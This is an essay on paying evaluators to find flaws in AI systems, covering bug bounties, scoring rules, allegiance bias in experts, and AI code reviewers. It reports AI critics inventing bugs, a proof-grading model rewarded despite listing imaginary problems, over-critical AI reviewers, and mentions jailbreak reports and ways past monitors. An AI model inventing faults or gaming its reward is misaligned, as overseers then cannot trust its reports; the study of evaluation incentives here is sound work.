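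Planted bugs can also make searching more attractive, because hunters know there is at least one prize to be won. A prize of just over 10 for one planted bug would let the sponsor cut the main reward from 120 to 100 and still get high effort. Gersbach and colleagues find that one planted bug is enough, and that it helps most when the sponsor has a small budget or cares a great deal about the real bugs. However, in their model the bug that best attracts searchers is an easy one, and finding it would be little evidence of how deeply anyone searched. The sponsor must also be able to prove afterwards that the bug was there from the start, for instance by publishing an encrypted description of it before the search begins.

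### Reports of flaws that do not exist

A reward also pays for false alarms that get through triage. Suppose the reward is 150, and a fabricated report costs 5 to write and has a 10% chance of acceptance. It earns 0.1 × 150 − 5 = 10 on average. An honest high-effort search earns 20, so two fabrications earn as much as weeks of real work, and the evaluator can send fifty. A fee f on every rejected report lowers the average to 10 − 0.9f, so fabrication loses money once the fee is above about 11.

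Being able to invent flaws also weakens an evaluator's motive to search, because an evaluator who finds no real flaw can still be rewarded for a made-up one. The reward needed for high effort therefore rises from 120 to about 128.

Carelessness can produce false alarms without any fraud. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models hunters who divide their time between looking for possible flaws and checking whether those flaws are real. In the model, a plain bounty doesn't penalize rejected reports, so hunters earn the most by doing no checking and sending every suspected flaw to the company to sort out. One large platform received more invalid reports than valid ones before it tightened its rules.

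Charging for bad reports is an old idea. Laszka and colleagues say Schechter proposed that testers pay the cost of processing their reports, and that nobody had adopted the proposal because it would keep too many testers away. The bug bounty platform Cantina has since introduced a milder version. Its *Deposits for Bounty Submissions* gives the example of a $100 deposit, which testers lose if they submit spam or exaggerate how serious a flaw is. Testers who report honestly get the deposit back even if triage rejects the report.

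That refund matters because a fee on every rejected report also discourages evaluators from reporting flaws they honestly suspect. In the example, sending a report is worthwhile only if its chance of acceptance exceeds (5 + f)/(150 + f), where f is the fee. With a fee of 12, the threshold is about 10%, which deters few reports except fabricated ones. With a fee of 50, it is 27.5%, so an evaluator who sees a one-in-four chance of a dangerous flaw doesn't report it.

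The drawback of refunds is that someone has to decide who was honest. Small deposits may also fail to deter fabrication when bounties are large. If a bounty were $10,000 and a fake report cost $5 to write, a $100 deposit would deter fabrication only if triage accepted fewer than about 1% of fakes. With a $10 deposit, the example in a later version of Cantina's page, that threshold falls to about 0.15%.

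*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) examines what happens when deposits, submission limits and demands for proof deter good researchers. These rules don't hinder attackers, who never use the bounty platform. In the base case, stricter rules cut the number of expert searchers from about 26 to 9. Attackers then find more flaws first, but the company has fewer reports to process, and the rules benefit it only if processing is expensive enough. Each remaining researcher succeeds more often, so platform operators who track success rates per researcher could think the rules were working even though researchers were finding fewer flaws overall.

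The model leaves out spam, and reducing spam is the main benefit of such rules. Its numbers are illustrative, and a more realistic value for the attackers' gains can change the result in the rules' favour. The model still shows that when honest searchers face the same obstacle, some of the savings come from missing flaws. A better triage team lowers the 10% chance of acceptance directly, without causing more flaws to be missed, as long as it does not reject real ones.

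### Hiring two opposed investigators

A bounty pays only for evidence of flaws. A sponsor could balance it by paying someone else to show that the system is safe, or could hire a single impartial investigator to look for evidence both ways. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, argue for opposed investigators, though a single impartial one sounds more sensible. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model in *Sequential Advocacy*.

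A hypothetical company is running a limited trial of an AI system. It would withdraw the system if its investigators found hard evidence of a flaw, and expand the trial if they found hard evidence that the safeguards work. If they found both or neither, it would leave the trial as it is. The company cannot observe how hard the investigators work. It can understand their evidence but could not prove in court what the evidence shows, so their pay has to depend on the company's decision.

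A single investigator who has found a flaw has no reason to look for reassuring evidence. Finding it would cancel out the flaw, and the company would do nothing, just as if the investigator had found nothing. Paying more when the company leaves the trial alone would solve that problem, but an investigator who had found nothing so far would then do best to stop. No payment based on the decision can make one person complete both searches if that person sees the first result before starting the second.

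Even an investigator who commits to both searches in advance is expensive. If each search costs 40 and succeeds with probability 0.4, as a high-effort search does in the example, the investigator must be paid 500 whenever the company changes course. That averages 240 for work that costs 80. Two opposed investigators need about 167 each, paid only if the decision goes their way. That happens 24% of the time for each, so each earns 40 on average and the pair costs 80. The company gets all the evidence for a third of the price, although neither investigator is impartial.

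Beniers and colleagues add that if both investigators work at once and one reports early, the other can no longer win and stops searching. The company can avoid this by letting one go first and setting the other's reward based on the result. After a report of a flaw, for example, it could offer the defender 100 for evidence strong enough to keep the trial going. Taking turns makes the process slower or leaves less time for each search.

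In AI evaluation, the defender has the harder job, because one successful attack proves that a flaw exists but no single test proves that a system has none. Failed attacks are strong evidence of safety only if the attackers tried hard. A defender can more easily rebut a particular claim, by showing that an attack no longer works or that a monitor catches it, which favors the version in which the defender goes second.

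Bounties also avoid the problem Dewatripont and Tirole set out to solve. A sponsor who can confirm a flaw can pay for finding it, whatever the company then decides, so later good news does not cancel the reward. There is still a case for opposed investigators, because *Partisan Advocates* extends the theory to contracts that pay for the information provided and finds that partisan experts cost less to hire than impartial ones even then.

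### Interested parties with something to hide

Dewatripont and Tirole assume that investigators cannot hide what they find. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) consider people who already have the evidence and can withhold it but not falsify it. As Beniers and colleagues summarise it, a sophisticated reader understands the parties' motives and draws conclusions from what they leave out. A less sophisticated reader learns only what someone chooses to disclose, and so benefits from several parties with conflicting interests, since bad news for one is usually good news for another.

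What a sophisticated reader can infer from silence depends on how likely they think it is that a test took place. Suppose a developer would publish a clean result from a high-effort test but hide a flaw. If the developer publishes nothing, a reader who is certain that the test took place can conclude that it found a flaw. If the reader thinks there was an even chance of a test, the probability of a flaw rises only from 50% to 64%, and if the chance of a test was one in ten, it rises to 52%. A developer's silence is therefore weak evidence of a flaw when the reader is unsure whether there was a test. Silence from an evaluator paid to find flaws is reassuring to the extent that the evaluator really searched.

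Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, model an adviser who searches for evidence and can hide what they find. The adviser wants the same outcome as the decision maker but starts with a different opinion about the facts. No money depends on the advice. An adviser who disagrees works harder, partly to win the argument and partly because the decision maker will hold a report with no evidence against the adviser, but also withholds more of the evidence that points the other way. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision maker should choose an adviser who disagrees at least a little. A reward for flaws should have a similar effect to a strong opinion, leading the evaluator to search more but report less about the attacks that failed.

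### Which claims about AI a checker can confirm

Both theories depend on evidence that nobody can fake, and they fit some AI flaws much better than others.

| What the theories need | A failure that others can reproduce | A judgement about overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can falsify the evidence | Mostly true, because triage can repeat the attack | Doubtful, because an evaluator can slant the interpretation |
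| The reader can tell what the evidence means | True of the failure, less so of its importance | Often false, since experts disagree about the same logs |
| The reader knows that evidence exists (Milgrom and Roberts) | False if tests may have taken place in secret | True if the developer has announced an assessment |
| Each side can get at the evidence | True for products on sale, false for internal models | Usually false, because the developer holds most of it |

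Suppose someone reports that a certain request makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon. A checker can send the same request and have an expert read the answer. But language models respond partly at random, so a real failure may not recur right away. If it happens in one of every 50 attempts on average and the checker tries ten times, there is an 82% chance that the checker will miss it and wrongly reject the report. It takes 114 attempts to have a 90% chance of seeing it. A bounty on AI failures therefore needs a rule for how many times to test a report. It also needs a frozen copy of the model, because an update could remove the failure before the checker confirms it.

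A judgement that a model is unlikely to undermine human control combines test results, logs and assumptions about future use, so a checker cannot rerun it like a test. If a sponsor paid for pessimistic judgements, evaluators could earn the money by interpreting unclear evidence harshly, and the people triaging reports would have no firm grounds to refuse payment. The sponsor can still pay for evidence that bears on the judgement, such as a demonstrated way to get past a monitor, but someone with no stake in the answer has to weigh that evidence and make the judgement.

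### Why a count of flaws is not a failure rate

The number of confirmed flaws depends on how hard evaluators search as well as on the system, so the count alone doesn't measure how dangerous the system is. In the example, raising the reward from 100 to 150 increases the average number of flaws reported from 0.15 to 0.4, although the system is the same. Reports of serious bugs in Google's software also rose in the summer of 2024 because Google had begun to pay more for them, not because the software had got worse.

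The number of reported flaws can also fall while flaws remain. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) models a hunter whose chance of finding each further bug is a constant fraction of the chance of finding the previous one. If that fraction is 0.8, the chance of finding the tenth bug is about 13% of the chance of finding the first. A month with few reports may therefore mean that only the hard flaws are left.

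Even a complete list of flaws would not give a failure rate, because a bounty pays once for each flaw, however often the flaw causes trouble. A system with one flaw that affects one conversation in a hundred fails a thousand times as often as a system with ten flaws that each affect one in a million. Estimating the rate requires checking a random sample of ordinary conversations, but evaluators paid per flaw look for the unusual conversations in which something breaks.

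### Paying for an accurate probability

A sponsor can ask the evaluator to estimate the chance of a flaw, and pay according to how well the estimate matches a later check. Let q be the probability of a flaw that the evaluator reports, and let y be 1 if the check finds a flaw and 0 if it does not. Reducing the pay in proportion to the distance between q and y rewards misreporting. An evaluator who believes that the chance of a flaw is 41% expects a distance of 0.41(1 − q) + 0.59q, which is smallest when q is zero, so it expects to earn the most by reporting that there is no risk.

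A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the average reward of a forecaster who reports P but believes Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for all P and Q

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P = Q, so that every dishonest report costs the forecaster something on average. The best-known example, the Brier score, uses the squared distance. For a yes-or-no question the sponsor can pay

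a − b(y − q)²

where a is a base payment and b sets the size of the penalty. An evaluator who believes that the probability is p expects a squared distance of (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The evaluator's report does not affect the second term, and the first is zero only if q = p, so honesty pays best. The logarithmic score depends instead on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, which makes the penalty unlimited for an evaluator who rules out a flaw that then appears. Both are in everyday use: the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and its rival Metaculus the logarithmic one, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025).

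Payment based on the Brier score can also reward effort. In the example, b must exceed about 245 to make high effort worthwhile. If the sponsor sets b at 250, an evaluator who finds nothing after a low-effort search does best to report 41%. Claiming 17%, as if the search had been thorough, would cost the evaluator 15 on average. The reader can therefore infer something about effort from the reported number, but not from a clean report by an evaluator paid for flaws. An evaluator who finds nothing with high effort but reports that a flaw is certain loses about 174 on average.

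This costs more than a bounty. If the sponsor can never ask for money back, the base payment has to be 250, and a high-effort evaluator receives about 229 on average. With a flaw reward of 125, the sponsor gets the same search for 50. The sponsor could cut the base payment to about 61, just enough to cover the evaluator's costs, but then one time in ten a flaw would turn up after a clean search, and the evaluator would owe more than 110. Few nonprofits could accept many contracts like that. Comparing evaluators' scores is also fair only if they have judged the same systems, as Gneiting and Raftery point out, since some systems are easier to predict than others.

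The later check also has to be good. If it catches only 80% of existing flaws, the report that pays the evaluator most after a high-effort search that found nothing falls from 17% to 13%, because the evaluator is paid for predicting what the check will find. A developer that chose a weak check could therefore get optimistic numbers from evaluators who were following their incentives.

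## Whether taking a side changes an evaluator's judgement

Proper scoring rules reward evaluators for reporting what they believe, but the rules can't help much if taking a side has already changed those beliefs. An evaluator rewarded for finding flaws might search harder and still weigh the results fairly. The reward might also make unclear evidence look worse than it is, which would replace optimism bias with pessimism bias. Researchers have tested this by giving people the same evidence but assigning them different sides.

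### Forensic experts who thought they had a client

In some American states, a court can keep a sex offender confined after a prison sentence ends if it considers the person too dangerous to release. Both sides hire psychologists or psychiatrists to score the risk. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) reports that in real cases the state's experts gave much higher scores than the defence's experts. Lawyers may choose experts who already lean their way, or experts may start to lean towards a side after it hires them (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014, *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*).

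Murrie, Boccaccini and two co-authors separated these explanations in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) by assigning the side at random. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two scoring instruments to 118 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who agreed to come back and score case files for $100 each, whatever scores they gave. About three weeks later, 108 returned. A lawyer spent 15 minutes telling half of them they were working for the prosecution and the other half they were working for the defence. Everyone then scored the same three offenders, whose files came from real cases, and some scored a fourth.

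The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) leaves more room for opinion than the Static-99R. For the PCL-R, the expert gives 0, 1 or 2 points for each of 20 traits, such as glibness and superficial charm, and the usual cutoff for psychopathy is 30 out of 40. The Static-99R relies mainly on facts in the record, such as the offender's age and previous convictions.

On the PCL-R, experts who believed they worked for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average. The researchers express such gaps as Cohen's d:

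d = (prosecution mean − defence mean) / s

where s is the standard deviation of scores among experts on the same side. The largest d was 0.85. If scores follow a bell curve, this means that the average prosecution expert gave a higher score than about 80% of the defence experts. The Static-99R scores moved in the same direction but by less, and the difference was statistically significant for only one of the four offenders, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013).

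The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini said that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. That comparison probably overstates the effect of allegiance, because experts on the same side also disagreed. An average difference of three points between the sides and a d of 0.85 imply a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. With that spread, about 11% of pairs would show such a gap even if nobody had taken a side, and adding the three-point difference raises that to about 27%. Taking a side after a 15-minute talk therefore still more than doubled the share of pairs with such a gap.

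The experiment had no neutral group, so it shows how far apart the two sides were but not which was closer to the truth. Not every expert showed the bias, and the experts were poor at guessing who did. When Murrie asked them who was most vulnerable to it, public employees named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

### When the evidence is clear

Later studies found that allegiance depends on the evidence and on what the researchers measure. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises an experiment by McAuliff and Arter (2016), who asked 100 experts on witness suggestibility to review a police interview with a five-year-old. The researchers varied which side had hired the expert and whether the officer had asked leading questions. The experts planned much the same testimony for either side when the interview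 was bad, but when it was good, prosecution experts focused on its strengths while defence experts still listed weaknesses. Yet the two sides did not differ significantly in their ratings of the interview's quality or the child's accuracy.

Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar split among 159 psychologists and psychology students who assessed an ambiguous abuse allegation. Those working for the defence chose more evidence against the allegation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer. They also rated it about seven points less credible on a 100-point scale, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance in this sample. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier studies that used the same case materials and letters from the hiring party, only one of which found an allegiance effect.

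An evaluator paid to find flaws resembles the defence experts in McAuliff and Arter's study. Such an evaluator may agree with everyone else that a system is sound overall and still write a report almost entirely about its weaknesses.

### Auditors, bargainers and debaters

Similar effects appear in very different jobs. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors five difficult accounting cases. Auditors who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The difference is modest, but the auditors had reason to be careful because they had recently left Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

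In their next experiment, Moore and colleagues put 112 members of the public into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. All of them read the same file about a company for sale. After advising their clients, the agents gave the experimenters a private estimate of the company's value, and earned an extra $3 if the estimate was within $3 million of a figure set by eight professors. The professors' figure was $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

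Buyers' agents are the closest match to evaluators who benefit from finding flaws, because their clients gain when the company looks worse. Their estimates were below the professors' figure by about as much as the sellers' agents' estimates were above it, so changing sides reversed the bias rather than removing it.

Agents paid a flat fee also leaned towards their clients, and tying pay to the sale price did not significantly increase the bias. The forensic experts were biased despite their flat fee too. An evaluator can therefore take a side even without a reward for finding flaws. A nonprofit that sees its job as exposing dangerous AI could lean towards pessimism even if it accepts no money from anyone with an interest in the result.

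*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) had 49 pairs of business students negotiate over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. Both students in each pair received the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, they predicted how much a real judge had awarded after reading the same evidence, and accurate predictions earned money or course credit. The judge had awarded $30,560. Among pairs who received no special instructions, the plaintiff's prediction was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's.

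Debating tournaments provide a larger test outside the laboratory because the organisers assign sides by lot. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) surveyed 473 debaters at four international competitions. After 15 minutes of preparation, debaters were more likely to believe factual claims that helped their side, with a gap of 7 percentage points between the two sides. They also thought that other teams arguing the same side were more likely to win, with a gap of 6 points. However, their side had no clear effect on how they divided money between charities before the debate.

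| Study | What people judged | Gap between sides | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murrie and colleagues, forensic experts | Psychopathy of an offender | About 3 points out of 40 | Up to 0.85 |
| Moore and colleagues, auditors | Whether to approve accounts | 8 percentage points | About 0.4 |
| Moore and colleagues, agents | Value of a company | $7.8 million | About 1.2 |
| Schwardmann and colleagues, debaters | Truth of factual claims | 7 percentage points | 0.26 |
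| Schwardmann and colleagues, debaters | Strength of their side's case | 6 percentage points | 0.23 |

The figures for auditors and agents in the last column are calculated from the averages and spreads that Moore and colleagues report. Across all three measures, Schwardmann and colleagues found effects about a fifth as large as the average in earlier laboratory studies. They suggest that journals may have favoured striking results and that laboratory researchers chose topics likely to divide people.

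Attempts to replicate some of the laboratory work support that suspicion. In an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, Babcock and colleagues compared students who learned their role before reading the file with students who learned it afterwards. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, found the same pattern when they repeated this comparison, but the effect on settlements was much smaller. They call the replication successful, although their Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, could not reproduce a related finding on self-serving beliefs, even with a larger sample. An effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, as in the debates, is therefore a safer guess for a new setting than the 0.85 from the forensic study.

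### Accuracy pay and warnings

Paying for accuracy did little to reduce debaters' bias. Schwardmann and colleagues gave debaters a chance to win a prize for accurate beliefs, which they scored using a version of the Brier score. At two of the tournaments, they also varied the prize at random between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize made no visible difference to beliefs about facts. The gap in confidence was 5 points with the larger prize and 9 with the smaller one, but this difference may have been due to chance. More experienced debaters showed less than half as much bias as other debaters on factual questions, but just as much in their confidence.

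One likely reason is that people underestimate how biased they are. In a further experiment, Moore and colleagues let agents bet on their private valuations. Of these agents, 57% bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', but only 25% were. They knew that their role had influenced them but underestimated by how much. Paying for accuracy worked in Gujarat because auditors there could avoid errors by taking the sample and writing down the number.

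Warnings fail for a similar reason. Babcock and colleagues report that negotiators who learned about the bias expected it in their opponents but considered themselves immune. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case, a more specific instruction, worked much better. The gap between predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%.

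That is an impressive result from only 49 pairs, but similar instructions have not worked as well on experts who assess witnesses. Otzipka and Volbert had half of their participants compare three explanations of the allegation in a grid, marking which evidence fitted each and crossing out any that fitted all three. This made no significant difference to their ratings or to the evidence they chose. An earlier study they review asked participants to consider evidence on both sides, which did not help either.

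A sponsor could still ask an evaluator paid to find flaws to list the best reasons to think each reported flaw is harmless, since this takes little effort. It could also have someone read the evidence before learning which side they are on, as half of the students did in the earlier lawsuit experiment.

### AI models that look for faults

Researchers can run a parallel test on AI models that review code or mathematical proofs by giving them work whose faults are already known. A model's training or instructions can push it towards finding faults, even though it has no client.

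*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticise code. People inserted bugs into code and then rated the critic's comments, so they could easily tell whether it had caught the bugs. CriticGPT caught more bugs than human contractors paid to review code, and it found hundreds of errors in training data that people had rated "flawless". It also invented bugs, but people working with it reported fewer imaginary bugs than it did alone and caught about as many real ones. OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4* adds that the company could adjust how aggressively the critic looked for problems, trading missed bugs against invented ones.

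*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that lists the problems in a mathematical proof and scores the proof. Its developers first trained it by rewarding scores that matched those of human experts, so it could receive the full reward for correctly scoring a bad proof even if every problem it listed was imaginary. They then added a second model to check whether the listed problems existed. *CAPE* (2025) reports that a check of this kind reduced invented problems from 19% to 4%. A sponsor who pays human evaluators for an accurate overall score faces the same risk, because a correct score does not show that the reasons for it are correct.

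Newer models have improved the tradeoff without removing it. OpenAI can instruct its later code reviewer to report only the most certain and critical problems, or as many findings as possible. With the second instruction, it catches more real bugs but also reports more spurious ones. GPT-5.1-Codex did better than GPT-5 on both.

The most detailed recent figures come from *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), which tested 12 AI reviewers on 114 pairs of computer-chip designs. Each pair contained one correct design and one with a bug, and the reviewer saw only one at a time. In total, the reviewers missed a bug 59 times and rejected a correct design 325 times. The last column below is calculated from these error rates for a company in which 5% of designs have a bug.

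| Reviewer | Bugs missed | Correct designs rejected | Share of warnings that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | About 74% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | About 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | About 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | About 8% |

GPT-4.1, a much older model than Claude Haiku 5.5, missed fewer bugs, but more than nine in ten of its warnings were false. Mahmud's instructions were neutral, so these models were too critical even without a reward for rejecting designs. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found the same tendency in ordinary software, and found that more elaborate instructions could make it worse.

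Reviewers caught some bugs partly by luck. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the faulty designs but identified the real fault in only 41% of them. Whoever triages the reports therefore has to check the explanation as well as the verdict. Gersbach and colleagues proposed planting bugs as a test of effort, but a reviewer that finds every planted bug may still miss real ones. On 42 designs that had both kinds, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones.

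### Whether two opposed evaluators cancel out

If each side pushes an evaluator in a predictable direction, a sponsor could hire one of each and take the average. In the theory of opposed investigators, partisans are also cheaper to motivate. But suppose a developer-paid evaluator overstates safety by b₁ and a flaw-paid evaluator understates it by b₂. The average then has a bias of

(b₁ − b₂) / 2

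which is zero only if the two biases are equal.

The biases of two opposing sides sometimes nearly cancel out. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, the buyers' and sellers' agents' estimates averaged $13.7 million, close to the professors' $14 million. In the online debates, the tournament judges, who had no side, answered the same factual questions, and their average was between those of the two groups of debaters.

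However, a sponsor usually hires one pair of evaluators, not dozens. The agents' valuations varied so much that about half of all pairs would average more than $3 million away from the professors' figure. The two evaluators' biases may also be unequal. In McAuliff and Arter's study, prosecution experts adjusted to a good interview but defence experts did not. They suggest that weaknesses are easier to point to because one bad question can spoil an interview. The same is true of AI systems, so an evaluator paid to find flaws may have more material to exaggerate than the opposing evaluator.

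Someone also has to see both reports and give them equal weight. According to Pacific Standard, research by Murrie and Boccaccini suggests that jurors in these cases trust the defence's experts less than the state's. An AI developer can also make the comparison unequal by redacting the evidence in a critical report while publishing its own case in full. The evaluators are unlikely to resolve their disagreement themselves. After an hour of debate, the debaters could list more of the other side's arguments, but their beliefs were about as far apart as before.

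Averaging evaluators' judgements makes little sense when the question is whether a particular flaw exists. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in which more than 80 AI agents, some of them told to refute the others, all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a serious vulnerability. One practical test showed that the vulnerability did not exist. Agents built on similar models probably share mistakes that giving some of them an opposing role doesn't correct.

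### What standardised scoring changes

The forensic experiment suggests that fixed scoring rules reduce the allegiance effect. An expert's impression of someone's charm in an interview can easily vary, but the expert has to count previous convictions the same way for either side. Large disagreements still occurred with the Static-99R. In 18% to 20% of pairs, the prosecution expert's score was higher by more than two standard errors, the usual allowance for measurement error.

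Experts can also agree on a score but disagree about what it means. Chevalier and colleagues, cited by Otzipka and Volbert, found that experts report and interpret Static-99R scores differently depending on which side usually hires them. An AI evaluation could fix the number of attempts, the definition of a successful attack and the severity scale before testing starts. An evaluator paid for finding flaws would then have less freedom to exaggerate each result, but could still choose which results to emphasise unless the rules also required every test to be reported.

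The order of the questions on the form can also matter, at least for AI reviewers. Mahmud's standard form asked for a verdict first and the reasons afterwards. In 15 cases, a model gave its verdict, then worked through the design and reached the opposite conclusion. Putting the reasons first and asking the model to trace the design step by step raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly because it rejected fewer correct designs. Asking for the same step-by-step reasoning after the verdict did not help.

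## What software bug bounties have found and where they fail

Netscape offered an early bug bounty for its web browser in 1995, and bounties have since produced the longest record of paying evaluators only when they find a flaw. HackerOne, which runs bounties for other firms, reached $100 million in total payments in May 2020 (Sridhar and Ng, 2021, *Hacking for good*).

### From scope to disclosure

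A bounty begins with rules on which products hunters may attack, which methods they may use, and what the company pays. Finding a flaw without such permission can be legally risky. Sridhar and Ng cite a survey of 1,698 leading hunters in which nearly a quarter had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared legal trouble. Some programmes are public, and others admit only invited hunters. Public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters on average, but roughly ten times as many invalid reports.

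A hunter who finds a suspected flaw submits a written report, preferably with a small program that demonstrates the attack. At Google, security engineers triage the reports, reading each one and passing real problems to the team that makes the product. Most reports lead to no bug, as Wang and colleagues explain, but a good one may lead to several.

The engineers also look for duplicates, because companies usually pay only the first person to report a flaw. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, collected 25,358 valid security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, and 15% of them repeated an earlier report. A hunter can therefore find a real flaw and not be paid, and the risk grows the longer a company takes to fix the flaw.

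The reward depends on how serious the flaw is. Google bases it on how sensitive the product is and what the flaw would let an attacker do. In July 2024, it raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010. Reviewers adjust the base amount for how practical the attack is and how good the report is, so most hunters receive much less than the top reward. After the increase, Google paid an average of $16,626 for flaws in its most sensitive services.

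Hunters normally agree to keep a flaw secret until the company has had time to repair it. Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days to repair flaws in the versions ordinary users run, and 12 days for flaws in development versions. After the repair, the company usually publishes an advisory, often with a CVE number, which identifies the flaw in a public catalogue.

### What the money has bought

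*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examined three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each, and Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, or roughly $3,000 each. These flaws made up 28% of the patched vulnerabilities listed in Chrome's advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's.

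According to the study's cost comparison, quoted in Network Computing, rewards averaged $485 a day for Chrome and $658 a day for Firefox, while one developer on a browser security team would have cost about $500 a day. Each company got around a quarter of its published fixes for the price of about one extra employee.

Bounties are a good bargain, but the comparison covers only the rewards. The companies also had to pay people to read the bad reports, and the hunters went unpaid for searches that found nothing. Finifter and colleagues found that most successful hunters had received only one reward, and that bounties typically brought in less than a full-time job. Bounties look so cheap in large part because an employee expects a salary even in a month without discoveries, while an evaluator paid per flaw earns nothing that month.

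### Why discoveries slow down

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* traces 35 public programmes on HackerOne. Discoveries usually peak within weeks of the launch and then decline roughly as

discoveries per week ∝ 1 / t^0.4

where t is the number of weeks since the launch. By the tenth week a typical programme receives about 40% as many valid reports as in the first, and by the hundredth about 16%. Some programmes differ a lot from this pattern: Twitter's produced discoveries at an almost constant rate.

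Individual hunters run out of ideas while the software still has flaws to find. Later bugs pay better, but not enough to offset the falling chance of finding one, so hunters do better by moving to another programme. Newcomers are therefore valuable to the company. A programme with twice as many hunters finds slightly more than twice as many bugs, presumably because people with different skills notice different things.

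It is less clear whether new programmes take hunters away from old ones. In the same study, each launch reduced reports to existing programmes by about one a month. Sridhar and Ng found no significant effect in a larger dataset of more than 50,000 valid reports, which included private programmes. They suggest that the earlier study may have reversed cause and effect, since companies might start bounties because existing ones are getting many reports. But that would link launches to more reports for existing programmes, not fewer. A likelier explanation for the different results is that private programmes keep a steadier group of hunters.

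Both studies found that older programmes receive fewer reports. In Sridhar and Ng's data, programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th, a large difference given that the median programme received four.

### How far reports respond to pay

Economists measure the response to pay as an elasticity, the percentage change in valid reports divided by the percentage change in the reward. Sridhar and Ng estimate it at 0.1 to 0.2 for the median programme. In their regressions, doubling the average reward is associated with about half an extra valid report a month, on top of the usual four. They conclude that hunters care mostly about things other than money, such as experience and reputation, and that small companies can therefore run useful bounties.

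Ng worked at HackerOne, which sells bounty programmes to small companies and so stood to benefit from that conclusion. The estimate is also probably too low, as they acknowledge, because they had no data on how severe the flaws were. A company whose remaining flaws are severe and hard to find will pay more per report and receive fewer reports, which makes high rewards look ineffective.

Google's increase in rewards in July 2024 is a better test because one company changed its rewards on a known date. Wang and colleagues found an overall elasticity of 0.21, close to the HackerOne figure, but an elasticity of 7.2 for flaws in the most sensitive services. Hunters reported six of these flaws in the 18 months before the change and 20 in the six months after it, while the average payment for them rose by 124%. The estimate is very uncertain because there were so few flaws, but the lower end of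 its 95% interval (2.2 to 32) is still about ten times the overall figure.

Part of the increase came from experienced hunters who turned to more valuable targets, and part from a small group of very productive newcomers, though the total number of newcomers hardly changed. When Wang and colleagues excluded Google's cloud products, which got their own programme and some publicity that October, the overall increase disappeared but the increase in top-tier flaws remained.

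The low overall figure therefore combines two kinds of hunter. Many people report a flaw they happened to come across, and paying them more doesn't lead them to find another. Professionals choose where to spend their time, so the size of the reward matters to them. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, surveyed hunters and found that rewards were among their strongest motives. A sponsor that wants serious flaws should raise the top prizes and leave the small ones alone, much as Google did.

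### Bounty hunters compared with employees

Infosecurity Magazine's *Bug Bounties Aren't Silver Bullet for Better Security* summarises research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 61 HackerOne programmes and one run by Facebook. A small elite of participants found the most flaws and the best ones, so the researchers suggested that many organisations might do better to spend the money on hiring such people directly.

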